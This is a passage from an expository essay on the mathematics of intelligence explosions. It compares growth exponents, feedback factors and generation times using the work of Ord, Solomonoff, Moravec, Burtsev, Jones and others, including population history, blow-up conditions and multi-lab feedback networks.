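Most of their objections are about what automation leaves unchanged. If every task is essential and hard to replace, a few that AI can't do will hold back the rest. Fishing out, where the easiest ideas are found first, would make φ negative, and AI would not fix this because a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond". AI might help more with another cause of slowing research, the years people spend learning what is already known. Some essential activities may also barely improve. Computers perform about a hundred billion times as many operations per second as they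 did in the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics limit power stations, and economic growth has not accelerated.

Charles Jones returned to that last objection in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks it is distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

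### Human population as a precedent

The best historical case for an exponent above one is the human population. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which means p = 2. Kremer modelled population and technology together and got hyperbolic growth in both.

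Jones's equation shows how this could happen. More people have more ideas, and for most of history better technology, especially in farming, let the land support more people. If population rises in proportion to technology, then L is a constant times A, as it is for AI systems on fixed hardware, where extra copies would take the place of extra people.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists how long the world's population took to double. Growing from 200 million to 400 million took about 1,100 years. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, which brought the population to 6.4 billion in 2000. The doubling times shrank unevenly, but on average each was 44 per cent as long as the one before. In hyperbolic growth with p = 2, each would be 50 per cent as long.

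This is the pattern behind the doomsday equation that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in *Doomsday* (1960). Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they had only 24 population estimates. On their curve, population doubles each time half the remaining time before the blow-up in November 2026 passes. From 1960, that meant a doubling by about 1993, and Willms notes that the real population in 1994 was slightly above the curve. The next doubling was due by about 2010 but didn't happen.

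Alexander's *1960* (2019), an essay on von Foerster's equation, dates the break from hyperbolic growth to the 1960s, when population growth slowed. The equation requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising with the population, so its forecast was bound to fail once the rate stopped rising. But the population was large and still growing quickly, so the totals stayed close to the forecast for about three decades. The end of hyperbolic growth can therefore appear in the growth rate well before it appears in the totals.

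The break came when people stopped turning gains from technology into larger families, and birth rates fell. Hunger wasn't the cause, since Time reported in 1960 that food technology in advanced countries was well ahead of population and that the United States had more crops than it wanted. Technology kept improving, so the only broken link in the loop was the one from technology to population. Alexander suggests that AI could repair the loop, because money can buy more AI researchers even if the human population doesn't grow.

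So population growth is evidence that a loop with an exponent above one can persist for many centuries and can end for a reason outside the equation. It provides little evidence about λ or β for AI software. The AI argument has a similar weak point, because it assumes that efficiency gains go back into research. A company could sell the extra computing capacity to customers, or a government could restrict its use, and either would weaken the loop even if ideas were no harder to find.

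### Slowing down is not stopping

Forethought's report calls the case with r below one a "fizzle", which is also Yudkowsky's name for a loop with k below one. In Yudkowsky's fizzle the improvements die out and the total gain approaches a ceiling, whereas in Forethought's the doublings continue but take longer each time. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later one takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that, very roughly, with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in 2025, which included the gains from more and better hardware. At r = 3, with the same first month, all the doublings together would take less than three months.

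Davidson and colleagues treat acceleration as one of five questions about AI-driven progress. The others are how suddenly AI takes over the research, how much faster progress is at first, how fast it could ever become, and where it levels off. Whether the exponent is above or below one answers only the question about acceleration, and the initial speed-up can matter more for a long time. In the slowing case from the table, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, if automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight, the growth rate jumps to 2.5 times its old level and then falls by about 7 per cent with each doubling of AI efficiency. The growth rate takes 13 doublings to return to its old level, and by then AI systems are about 10,000 times as efficient as when automation began.

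## The feedback-delay view: growth can outrun an exponential without blowing up

The equation dA/dt = cA^p has no generation time. In it, a gain in AI efficiency starts to speed up research immediately, with no delay for training, testing or installation. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this simplification merges two kinds of explosive growth. Both outrun every exponential, but one blows up, reaching infinity at a finite date, while the other stays finite forever. He thinks a blow-up is harder to get than the economists' equation suggests, because the rounds of the feedback loop would have to shrink towards zero length.

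An earlier forum post, *Why AI may not foom*, objected that Yudkowsky's uranium pile offers little insight into how long self-improvement would take. Ord goes further, since in his models the length of a round affects both how fast growth is and what kind of growth is possible.

### A gap between exponential growth and blow-up

Ord starts in continuous time and replaces the power A^p with any function of capability:

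dA/dt = f(A)

Growth outruns every exponential if the proportional growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually rises above every fixed level for good. Whether it also blows up depends on the waiting times, which now add up to

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A = A(0) to A = ∞

If this integral is finite, capability reaches infinity at t*, provided the function stays above zero at every level of capability. Otherwise growth would stall. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) had already applied this test to AI and proposed controls, such as power caps, that would keep the integral infinite.

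With a power of A, the two tests always agree. Ord's counterexample is a function that isn't a power:

dA/dt = A ln A

The proportional growth rate here is ln A, which rises without limit, so growth outruns every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln(ln A), and that also rises without limit, though very slowly. The climb to infinity therefore takes for ever. The solution is

A(t) = A(0)^(e^t)

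which is doubly exponential growth, an exponential in the exponent. Capability squares, where an exponential would only double, in a fixed time of about 0.69 units. Going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million.

The elasticity of f, meaning the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by one per cent, is 1 + 1/ln A. It is above one for every A above 1, but it falls towards one as A grows, from 2.44 when A is 2 to 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. So an elasticity above one everywhere isn't enough for a blow-up. The elasticity has to stay far enough above one, as it does with a constant p of 1.01.

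A curve that blows up can spend nearly all its time far behind one that doesn't. Suppose both start at 2, with c = 1. By time 5 the A ln A curve has passed 10^44, while the curve with p = 1.01 has reached about 350. The second curve stays far behind until the last instant before it blows up, at about time 99. Ord's table of growth rates includes an even stranger case, dA/dt = e^A. If A starts at zero, it becomes infinite at time 1, yet a millionth of a time unit earlier it has only reached about 14.

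A rising growth rate is also not enough to show that growth is hyperbolic, though a reader of the economics-based papers might take it that way. Ord imagines a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the rate keeps rising in equal steps, capability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It grows about 1,300-fold in a year but does not become infinite at any date.

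Ord suggests one way a function like A ln A could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each one contributes in proportion to ln A, because each benefits a little from what the others find. Their total contribution is then proportional to A ln A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil defended the same form with the same argument, and he preferred it because he didn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

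The zone between exponential growth and blow-up is narrow, however, and Ord says that ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of it. Even a small effect would be enough. If dA/dt = A^0.9 ln A, for example, the proportional growth rate rises until A is about 22,000 and then falls permanently. Ord writes that if continuous time were all we had to consider, this kind of growth would be little more than an interesting footnote.

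### Why fixed rounds cannot blow up

Each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before it is amplified again. People barely notice steps that short, and a continuous equation describes the rise well enough. In AI research, a step may last months or years.

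Counting in rounds, the equation becomes

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where A(n) is capability after n rounds. If every round takes the same time, no choice of f can produce a blow-up. Only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each of them adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, since growth then can't exceed that of a loop in which every round takes the minimum.

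If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, then in continuous time A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at time 1. In rounds of length 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, so growth is doubly exponential, but A is finite at every date. Faster-than-exponential growth without a blow-up requires a carefully chosen f in continuous time, but in fixed rounds any f that outgrows every multiple of A produces it.

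This doesn't depend on progress arriving in neat steps. Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which today's progress depends on capability one generation time ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, for a version of the economists' model in which better AI raises research effort only after a delay D. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents a blow-up when r is above one, but growth is much faster when the delay is shorter. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r over each delay. At their illustrative r of 1.386, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 2.1 delays, which is 13 months if D is six months and 15 days if D is one week.

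### The two conditions for a blow-up

If the length of a round can change, a blow-up becomes possible again. Let T(n) be the length of round n and ΔA(n) the gain in that round. Ord proves that capability blows up if and only if both of these hold:

- the round lengths T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite time;
- the gains ΔA(1) + ΔA(2) + ΔA(3) + … add up to infinity.

He calls the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition and the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

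The proof has three cases. If the round lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the round lengths and the gains both have finite totals, infinitely many rounds finish, but capability never rises above its starting level plus the total gain. If the round lengths have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, every round finishes within that total time, and capability passes every finite level before the time is up.

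Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. Two of Ord's examples show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2^A. The round lengths, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, add up to infinity, so there is no blow-up. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability. These round lengths add up to about 100.6, while the gains add up to infinity, so there is a blow-up.

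The classification has little to do with speed. Suppose both loops start at 1. The loop that never blows up reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in its first three rounds and a 620-digit number in its fourth, all by about time 2.1. The loop that does blow up has reached only about 500 by time 100, roughly half a time unit before it becomes infinite. For anyone concerned with the next few units of time, the loop that never blows up is much more worrying.

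The theorem concerns the length of a round, not the doubling time, which depends on both how long a round takes and how much it achieves. Suppose each round takes a month, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from a month to half a month to about a week, and it keeps halving each month if the pattern continues. Growth is faster than exponential, but capability has risen only 128-fold after three months and is still finite after any number of months. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is therefore a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but growth can blow up only if the rounds themselves get shorter.

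### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, described a mechanism in 1985 that could shorten the rounds. Computers had been getting faster at a steady exponential rate. If AI systems running on those computers did the research that kept the trend going, a doubling of computer speed would double the speed of the researchers and so halve the time to the next doubling. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months:

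2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings finish by the end of year four. Each round only doubles capability, so the multiplication factor k stays fixed at 2 and the explosive growth comes entirely from T.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a continuous model with two linked equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, measured so that it starts at 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

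dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

Money and cheap computing add researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. He chose the constant 0.1733 so that a community of fixed size would double x every four years, the rate he saw at the time. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = 0.1733(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is close to hyperbolic with p = 2. If R is 1, which is enough spending at initial prices to match the whole human community in a year, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years.

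Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity and wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down. He identified the weak point as the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. Past falls had relied on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought growth of at least 100-fold was very likely over the 11 years of his middle case.

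The roboticist Hans Moravec later asked how much faster each generation of machines would have to be for progress to blow up. By Ord's account, he found that exponential improvement isn't necessary. If generation n is n² times as fast as the first, the first four generations take 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years, and all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If generation n is only n times as fast, the first four take 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and the total grows without limit. There is then no blow-up, although more than 12,000 generations have passed by year 20.

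Moravec then narrowed the boundary to speed-ups slightly greater than n × ln n × ln(ln n) × ⋯. Ord found the same boundary for f(A) in continuous time, with A in place of n.

### The floor under the generation time

In the mathematics, rounds can keep getting shorter forever, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers could bring their length arbitrarily close to zero. The loops he considers take from decades (designing a successor to the machines that print the finest chip circuits) to months (improving a model's initial training) to seconds (rewriting the scaffold around the model).

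Training AI models, running experiments and making chips all involve waiting for steps to finish. A training run updates a model many times, and each update starts from the result of the last, so extra chips can't run them all at once. An experiment has to finish before its result can guide the next one. A chip goes through its manufacturing steps in order. AI researchers who think a thousand times faster would spend less time thinking between these steps, but their speed alone wouldn't shorten the steps themselves. They might find faster methods, as Eth and Davidson expect for training, but each method would still take some minimum amount of time.

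Ord argues that the scaffold loop doesn't get round this, even though it takes only seconds, because fast loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. An AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would make some gains and then stop improving, because the model underneath stays the same. As with the pile's prompt neutrons, the question is whether the fast loops can sustain growth by themselves. Ord's claim that they can't is plausible for scaffolds, but it is a judgement that he doesn't test against data.

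If rounds do have a minimum length and each round improves capability by a constant proportion, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases:

- Human researchers drive exponential growth at today's sort of pace.
- AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs and growth is faster than exponential.
- The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
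- Capability nears some ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. It might come from the design of silicon chips or neural networks, or from training data that lacks the information needed for many skills.

Suppose each round raises capability by 10 per cent and at first takes 26 weeks, a pace of 21 per cent growth a year. Each round is then a tenth shorter than the one before, until rounds last a week. Reaching that point takes 31 rounds and 4.8 years, in which capability rises only 19-fold. Capability then rises about 142-fold every year, so most of the growth in this case comes in the exponential phase, after rounds have stopped getting shorter.

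Without the floor, the same loop would blow up ten weeks after its rounds had shortened to a week. A hyperbolic curve fitted to the accelerating phase would fit very well for years and then fail almost at once, much as von Foerster's population curve eventually did. Here, though, growth would still be extremely steep after the curve failed.

This argument assumes that each round brings the same proportional gain. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the rounds stop getting shorter. If the proportional gain keeps rising, growth stays faster than exponential even after that point. Ord finds a constant proportional gain quite plausible but offers no measurement of it.

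### How much a distant floor changes

A floor on the doubling time always rules out reaching infinity in finite time, but we can infer little from that about any particular level of capability. The table uses the doubling series from Ord's version of Solomonoff, in which the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. It shows what happens when the shortening stops at different points.

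| Shortest possible doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| no floor (blow-up at year 4) | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| one day | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| one month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years |
| six months | 7 years | 12 years |
| one year | 11 years | 21 years |
| two years (no shortening) | 20 years | 40 years |

If doublings can shrink to a day, the floor makes almost no difference over a millionfold range. A one-month floor adds a little over a year. The floor turns a sudden explosion into something closer to ordinary fast growth only when it is within a factor of a few of the starting doubling time. So Ord's theorem alone doesn't settle whether a takeoff would feel explosive. That depends on how far T can fall, and every row below the first is compatible with T never reaching zero.

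The gap is even smaller when the gains per round grow. The equation dA/dt = A², which blows up at time 1, can be applied in fixed rounds of 0.01, so that each round adds 0.01 × A². The loop follows the hyperbola closely at first and then falls behind. At time 1, when the hyperbola is infinite, the loop has reached only about 30, but eight rounds later, at time 1.08, it has passed a million. Although T never falls, capability passes a million only about 8 per cent later than it does on the hyperbola.

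Ord's theorem is about what happens as time or capability goes to infinity, so these cases don't refute it. He acknowledges that his classification may lose some of its meaning once a real process runs into limits, and he warns that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether a loop would blow up. The useful part of his argument for forecasting is the attention to T. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also notes that a delay can become the limiting factor as research speeds up, and a forecast based on p alone can't represent that.

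Ord says explicitly that growth without a blow-up can still be dangerous. Faster AI research would probably leave less time for safety work and for society to respond, and it would widen the gap between the leading developer and a rival a few months behind. These effects don't require progress to become infinite, or even to grow faster than exponentially. If human researchers alone would have produced the path A(t), and AI speeds it up to A(10t), each year brings a decade of progress. A feedback loop would have this effect if its rounds became ten times shorter and then stayed that length, with the same gain per round as before.

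## How the factor and the exponent convert into each other

If each round of a feedback loop multiplies capability by k and takes time T, capability grows at a rate of ln k / T. The factor k and the generation time T determine how high the growth rate is, while the growth exponent p describes how that rate changes as capability rises. If the rounds are short enough to treat growth as continuous, the conversion is

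p = 1 + (change in ln k) − (change in T)

where both changes are percentages for a one per cent rise in capability.

If k stays at 1.1 and each one per cent rise in capability shortens the rounds by 0.1 per cent, p is 1.1. If k stayed at 10, p would still be 1.1, although growth would start about 24 times as fast. If the rounds lengthen by 0.1 per cent instead, p is 0.9 with either k. So when k is fixed above one, p can be above, at or below one, depending on how the length of the rounds changes with capability.

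### What a round multiplies

A round can also multiply the logarithm of capability. Doubling the logarithm squares capability, so 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256. The table shows both kinds of multiplication, each with rounds of constant length and with rounds that get shorter. Capability A starts at 2 in every case, and the first round takes one unit of time.

| What each round does | Length of rounds | A after rounds 1 to 4 | End of round 4 | Growth |
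|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiplies A by k = 2 | fixed | 4, 8, 16, 32 | time 4 | exponential |
| multiplies A by k = 2 | proportional to 1/A | 4, 8, 16, 32 | time 1.875 | hyperbola, blow-up at time 2 |
| multiplies ln A by r = 2 | fixed | 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | time 4 | double exponential, no blow-up |
| multiplies ln A by r = 2 | each half as long as the last | 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | time 1.875 | blow-up at time 2 |

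The hyperbola in the table is the p = 2 curve from the growth equation. If the rounds get shorter in proportion to 1/A^q, with k fixed, then p = 1 + q. Any shortening of this kind leads to a blow-up because the round lengths add up to a finite total, as Ord's theorem requires.

No constant exponent p describes either of the two cases in which each round multiplies the logarithm of capability. With fixed rounds, capability follows a curve like the one for dA/dt = A ln A. With rounds that halve, it follows dA/dt proportional to A(ln A)². The elasticity of A(ln A)² is 1 + 2/ln A, which falls towards one as capability grows, even though the curve blows up in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that A(ln A)² eventually produces faster growth than any hyperbola, though less of that growth happens in the final moment. An observer who measured the exponent over successively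 later periods would find it approaching one and might wrongly conclude that growth was becoming exponential.

The quantity that a round multiplies also depends on the choice of scale. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A program whose Elo rating rises linearly by 400 points a year becomes ten times stronger each year on the basic measure. Similarly, when capability grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially, so changing the scale moves the loop to a different row of the table.

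Ord shows that a blow-up survives such a change of measure, as long as neither measure can grow without limit unless the other does too. Faster-than-exponential growth may not survive it. A claim that p is above one therefore means little unless it specifies what A measures. This is less of a problem for the economists' A than it would be for a test score, because their A has a natural unit, the research labour that each unit of compute yields. The length of a round doesn't depend on the scale.

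### Returns to research as a factor for doublings

In the economists' model, the quantity multiplied each round is a number of doublings. This follows from the definition of r, the returns to research, once AI systems do all the research.

If a company doubles its stock of chips, its research effort doubles, which eventually raises efficiency by r doublings. Those raise effort by another r doublings, which raise efficiency by a further r² doublings. The next round adds r³, and each later round multiplies the gain by r again. So r is a multiplication factor, like k for neutrons, with a doubling as the unit.

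At r = 1.2, the first three rounds add 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 doublings, and the tenth adds 6.2. At r = 0.7, the first three add 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34, and the additions keep shrinking toward zero. Including the original doubling, the total approaches 3.3 doublings, so research effort ends up about ten times as high as it would have been without the extra chips.

This derivation assumes that λ and β stay constant through all the rounds. It also leaves open how long a round takes. In Jones's equation, each one per cent by which efficiency pulls ahead of its old path lowers the growth rate by β per cent. The boost from extra effort therefore fades at a pace of β times the growth rate, and most of its effect arrives within about

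T ≈ 1 / (β × growth rate)

With β = 0.5, a round lasts about 17 months if efficiency doubles every six months, and about nine if it doubles every three. Rounds get shorter whenever growth speeds up, and the equation lets them shrink to zero. This is why the same value of r, if above one, can lead to two kinds of growth. Jones's equation reaches infinity in finite time, whereas Li and colleagues, who added a fixed delay, found double exponential growth.

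Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in both forms. They start from the elasticity of progress to existing efficiency, which is p, and split it into two parts:

- the direct effect of existing efficiency on further discoveries, which is 1 − β in Jones's notation;
- the effect that runs through AI capability to research effort, and from there to new discoveries.

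Progress accelerates if the parts add up to more than one. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing by what remains on the right turns this sum into a product:

(returns to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The returns to research are r, and the product is the strength of the whole loop, s. If better AI raises research effort one for one, s equals r. If people still do much of the work, it is lower. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. If a one per cent gain in efficiency then raises research effort by only half a per cent, s is 0.6 and p is 0.8. The general relation is

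p = 1 + β(s − 1)

which is the earlier formula linking p and r, with s in place of r. The exponent and the loop factor cross one together, as long as β is positive. If β were zero or negative, existing knowledge would help research so much that even a fixed human workforce could sustain exponential growth or better, and the division would no longer make sense.

The weakest part of this conversion is the assumption that λ and β are constant. Trammell's doubts about coordinating ever larger groups of AI researchers imply that λ falls as their number grows. Cunningham and colleagues give another example, in which training an AI system depends on two processes whose compute requirements add together, and AI can improve only one of them. If each process uses half the compute, even an infinite improvement in one can only double overall efficiency. As the improving process needs less compute, further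 gains in it matter less, and s falls towards zero. They call the result a growth spurt.

The assumption that efficiency is equivalent to extra researchers is also questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper. Its own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. The feedback loop then runs through both, so an estimate of r from efficiency alone would miss the effect of the share of tasks.

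### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe how many new infections each infection causes. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a similar number for AI research in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He measures capability x by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale. One more unit of x means that costs have fallen by a factor of e, or about 2.72. His equation is

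dx/dt = b × f(x(t)) × e^(Φ(x(t − T)))

Here b is the basic speed of research, which depends on staff, money and compute. The function f falls as capability rises, because further progress gets harder. The last factor is the feedback from AI, and it depends on capability one generation time ago, since an improvement has to reach a working successor system before it can speed up research. (The paper writes r for b and τ for T.)

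Three quantities determine whether the loop amplifies gains. The feedback gain a is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is how much of that gain survives testing, training and deployment. Letting AI agents work without supervision doesn't guarantee a high χ, since most of their results may fail evaluation, and a lab with many human reviewers can still have a high χ if the reviews are quick and effective. The hardening rate σ is how fast f falls as capability advances.

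Now suppose an unexpected discovery puts capability slightly ahead of its expected path. The harder problems ahead reduce the lead in proportion to σ, while the feedback increases it, after a delay, in proportion to χa. The lead grows if the feedback outweighs the hardening, so the reproduction number is

R = χa / σ

and its threshold is one. The speed of progress multiplies both effects equally and cancels out. Doubling a lab's staff can therefore make progress faster without changing R.

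Burtsev's R and the economists' r turn out to be the same number if the two models make the same assumptions. Let f be e^(−βx), so that each unit of capability makes progress harder by the same proportion, and let the feedback Φ be λx. Then σ = β, χa = λ and R = λ/β. Writing A = e^x and setting the delay to zero gives

dA/dt = bA^(1+λ−β)

which is the growth equation for fully automated research with fixed compute. An R above one then means a p above one. With a delay, the threshold stays where it was, but the blow-up disappears.

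The delay also limits how quickly the loop can amplify a lead. As research gets faster, the growth rate of the lead approaches

ln R / T

which is the formula for a chain reaction, with R in place of k. Suppose R is 1.5 and T is six months. However fast research becomes, the lead cannot double more than about once every ten months. If research is slow, so that a lead would fade by only about 10 per cent a year without feedback, the same R and T give a doubling time of about 15 years. A loop can thus be well above its threshold for a decade without anyone noticing much acceleration. Because x is already a logarithm, a lead in x that grows exponentially is a lead in A that grows doubly exponentially.

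### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev then simulates the model with a ceiling on capability. Today's capability is 0 and the ceiling is 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning far stronger performance, is at 0.8. Research gets harder near the ceiling, and χ rises from one half towards one as capability grows. The delay is six months. He chose the basic research speed so that, without any feedback, AGI would arrive in 24 years, in line with surveys that put the median date around 2050.

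Only the feedback gain a differs between the scenarios. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

| Feedback gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The loop with a = 0.5 never comes close to the threshold, but it still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and ASI by 22. At a = 3, R rises just above one while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well short of AGI. R is below one everywhere else, but ASI still arrives 71 years sooner than it would without feedback.

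In that case, crossing the threshold makes little difference to when ASI arrives. A rough calculation with Burtsev's equation, ignoring the delay, puts ASI about 24 years away at a = 3. At a = 2.8, R peaks at 0.99 and never reaches one, but the same calculation gives about 26 years. The loop starts to amplify small leads at the threshold, but progress doesn't suddenly speed up there, because feedback just below the threshold helps almost as much as feedback just above it.

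At a = 15, the gap between AGI and ASI is shorter than the six-month delay. All the feedback between the two dates therefore comes from AI systems below the AGI threshold. So in the model, the last stage of progress can take less than one round, even though the delay rules out a blow-up.

In the three scenarios where R exceeds one, it falls below one again before capability reaches the ceiling. Burtsev treats the ceiling as specific to one research approach, such as a type of model architecture. A breakthrough could raise the ceiling and immediately increase R, so R might rise above one several times, with slower periods between. He stresses that no direct measurements constrain a, the shape of f or the rise in χ, and that the dates follow from his assumptions and are not forecasts.

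### Several loops together

If gains pass between labs, a lab's own factor isn't enough to tell whether improvement will grow or shrink. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two labs leads to 0.7 units at the same lab and 0.4 units at the other in the next round. If the labs share nothing, one unit shrinks to 0.7, 0.49 and then 0.34 units over three rounds. If they share and both start with one unit, each has 1.1 units after one round and 1.21 after two. The pair therefore has a factor of 1.1, even though each lab's own factor is 0.7.

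For any number of labs, these transfers form a matrix with a row for each lab that receives gains and a column for each lab that produces them. After enough rounds, the mix of gains among connected labs usually stops changing, and each further round multiplies every lab's gains by the same number, called the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. The combined loop sustains itself if this number exceeds one.

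Gains that pass from one lab to another raise the eigenvalue only if they can return to the lab where they started. If lab B learns from lab A but A learns nothing from B, the pair's factor stays at 0.7 no matter how much B learns. For two labs with the same internal factor, the eigenvalue is that factor plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. Transfers of 0.8 one way and 0.1 the other give 0.98, which is still below one, although their total is higher than in the example with 0.4 each way. This makes Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky precise, since a project's own factor can be far below one while the world's is above one.

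Burtsev simulates three such networks. They start from the a = 3 scenario and differ in research effort, delay and link strength.

| Network | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed labs with weak links | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| open ecosystem with strong links | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| competing blocs with uneven links | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

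The leading closed lab starts with a factor of exactly one. In the other two networks every lab or bloc starts below one, and the links raise the competing blocs' combined factor to about 1.15. The blocs reach AGI first because they put in the most effort, but the open ecosystem gets from AGI to ASI fastest, although it puts in the least effort. The table illustrates that a network can speed up sharply even when none of its members could do so alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because effort, delay and links all vary at once.

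Economists have a corresponding condition for whole sectors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a blow-up within six years.

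Cunningham and colleagues' condition is also a dominant eigenvalue above one, but of a matrix of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which one input, such as training compute, accumulates faster when another input rises by one per cent. This is the exponent version of the condition, and Burtsev's matrix is the factor version. For the two labs above, with β = 0.5 at both, the factor matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the elasticity matrix has one of 1.05, and these are related in the same way as r and p.

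In one of these economic loops, AI capability generates income, the income buys more chips, and the chips increase capability, all without any improvement in algorithms. This kind of loop can push the total above one even if software research alone contributes less than one.

Sometimes the factors can be added. In a 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues consider three loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips and builds more chips. They add the loops' values of r and predict acceleration if the total exceeds one. This works because an improvement of any kind gives all three loops more AI labour. If software and chip design each have r = 0.6, a doubling of AI labour yields 1.2 doublings of further AI labour, so the two loops accelerate together although neither would alone. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per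 cent for software with chip design, and 90 per cent for all three. These are rough judgements, and they warn that the three values are correlated, because all the loops are weaker if extra intelligence doesn't help research much.

You can't work out how fast growth will be from the sum of the factors alone. Suppose a software loop has a factor of 0.8 and takes a month, while a chip loop adds 0.3 and takes three years. The total is 1.1, but the software loop can't sustain growth without the chip loop, so the gains in each period double only about every six years. The slow chip loop limits the growth rate, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. If the monthly software loop had the whole factor of 1.1, the gains would double every seven months.

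### What a loop below one does

When its factor is below one, a loop still multiplies growth that comes from outside it. Suppose more human researchers and more chips would by themselves raise AI efficiency at a steady rate g₀. Each one per cent of growth in efficiency leads to a further s per cent through the loop, so the total growth rate g satisfies

g = g₀ + s × g

and therefore

g = g₀ / (1 − s)

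This has the same form as the steady neutron level in a pile with k below one, except that here a growth rate settles. A tentative calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's loop at roughly s = 0.6, which makes growth 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. The multiplier is 5 at s = 0.8 and 10 at s = 0.9. If outside inputs alone would double efficiency once a year, a loop with s = 0.9 would double it ten times a year, a gain of about a thousandfold, while still below the threshold.

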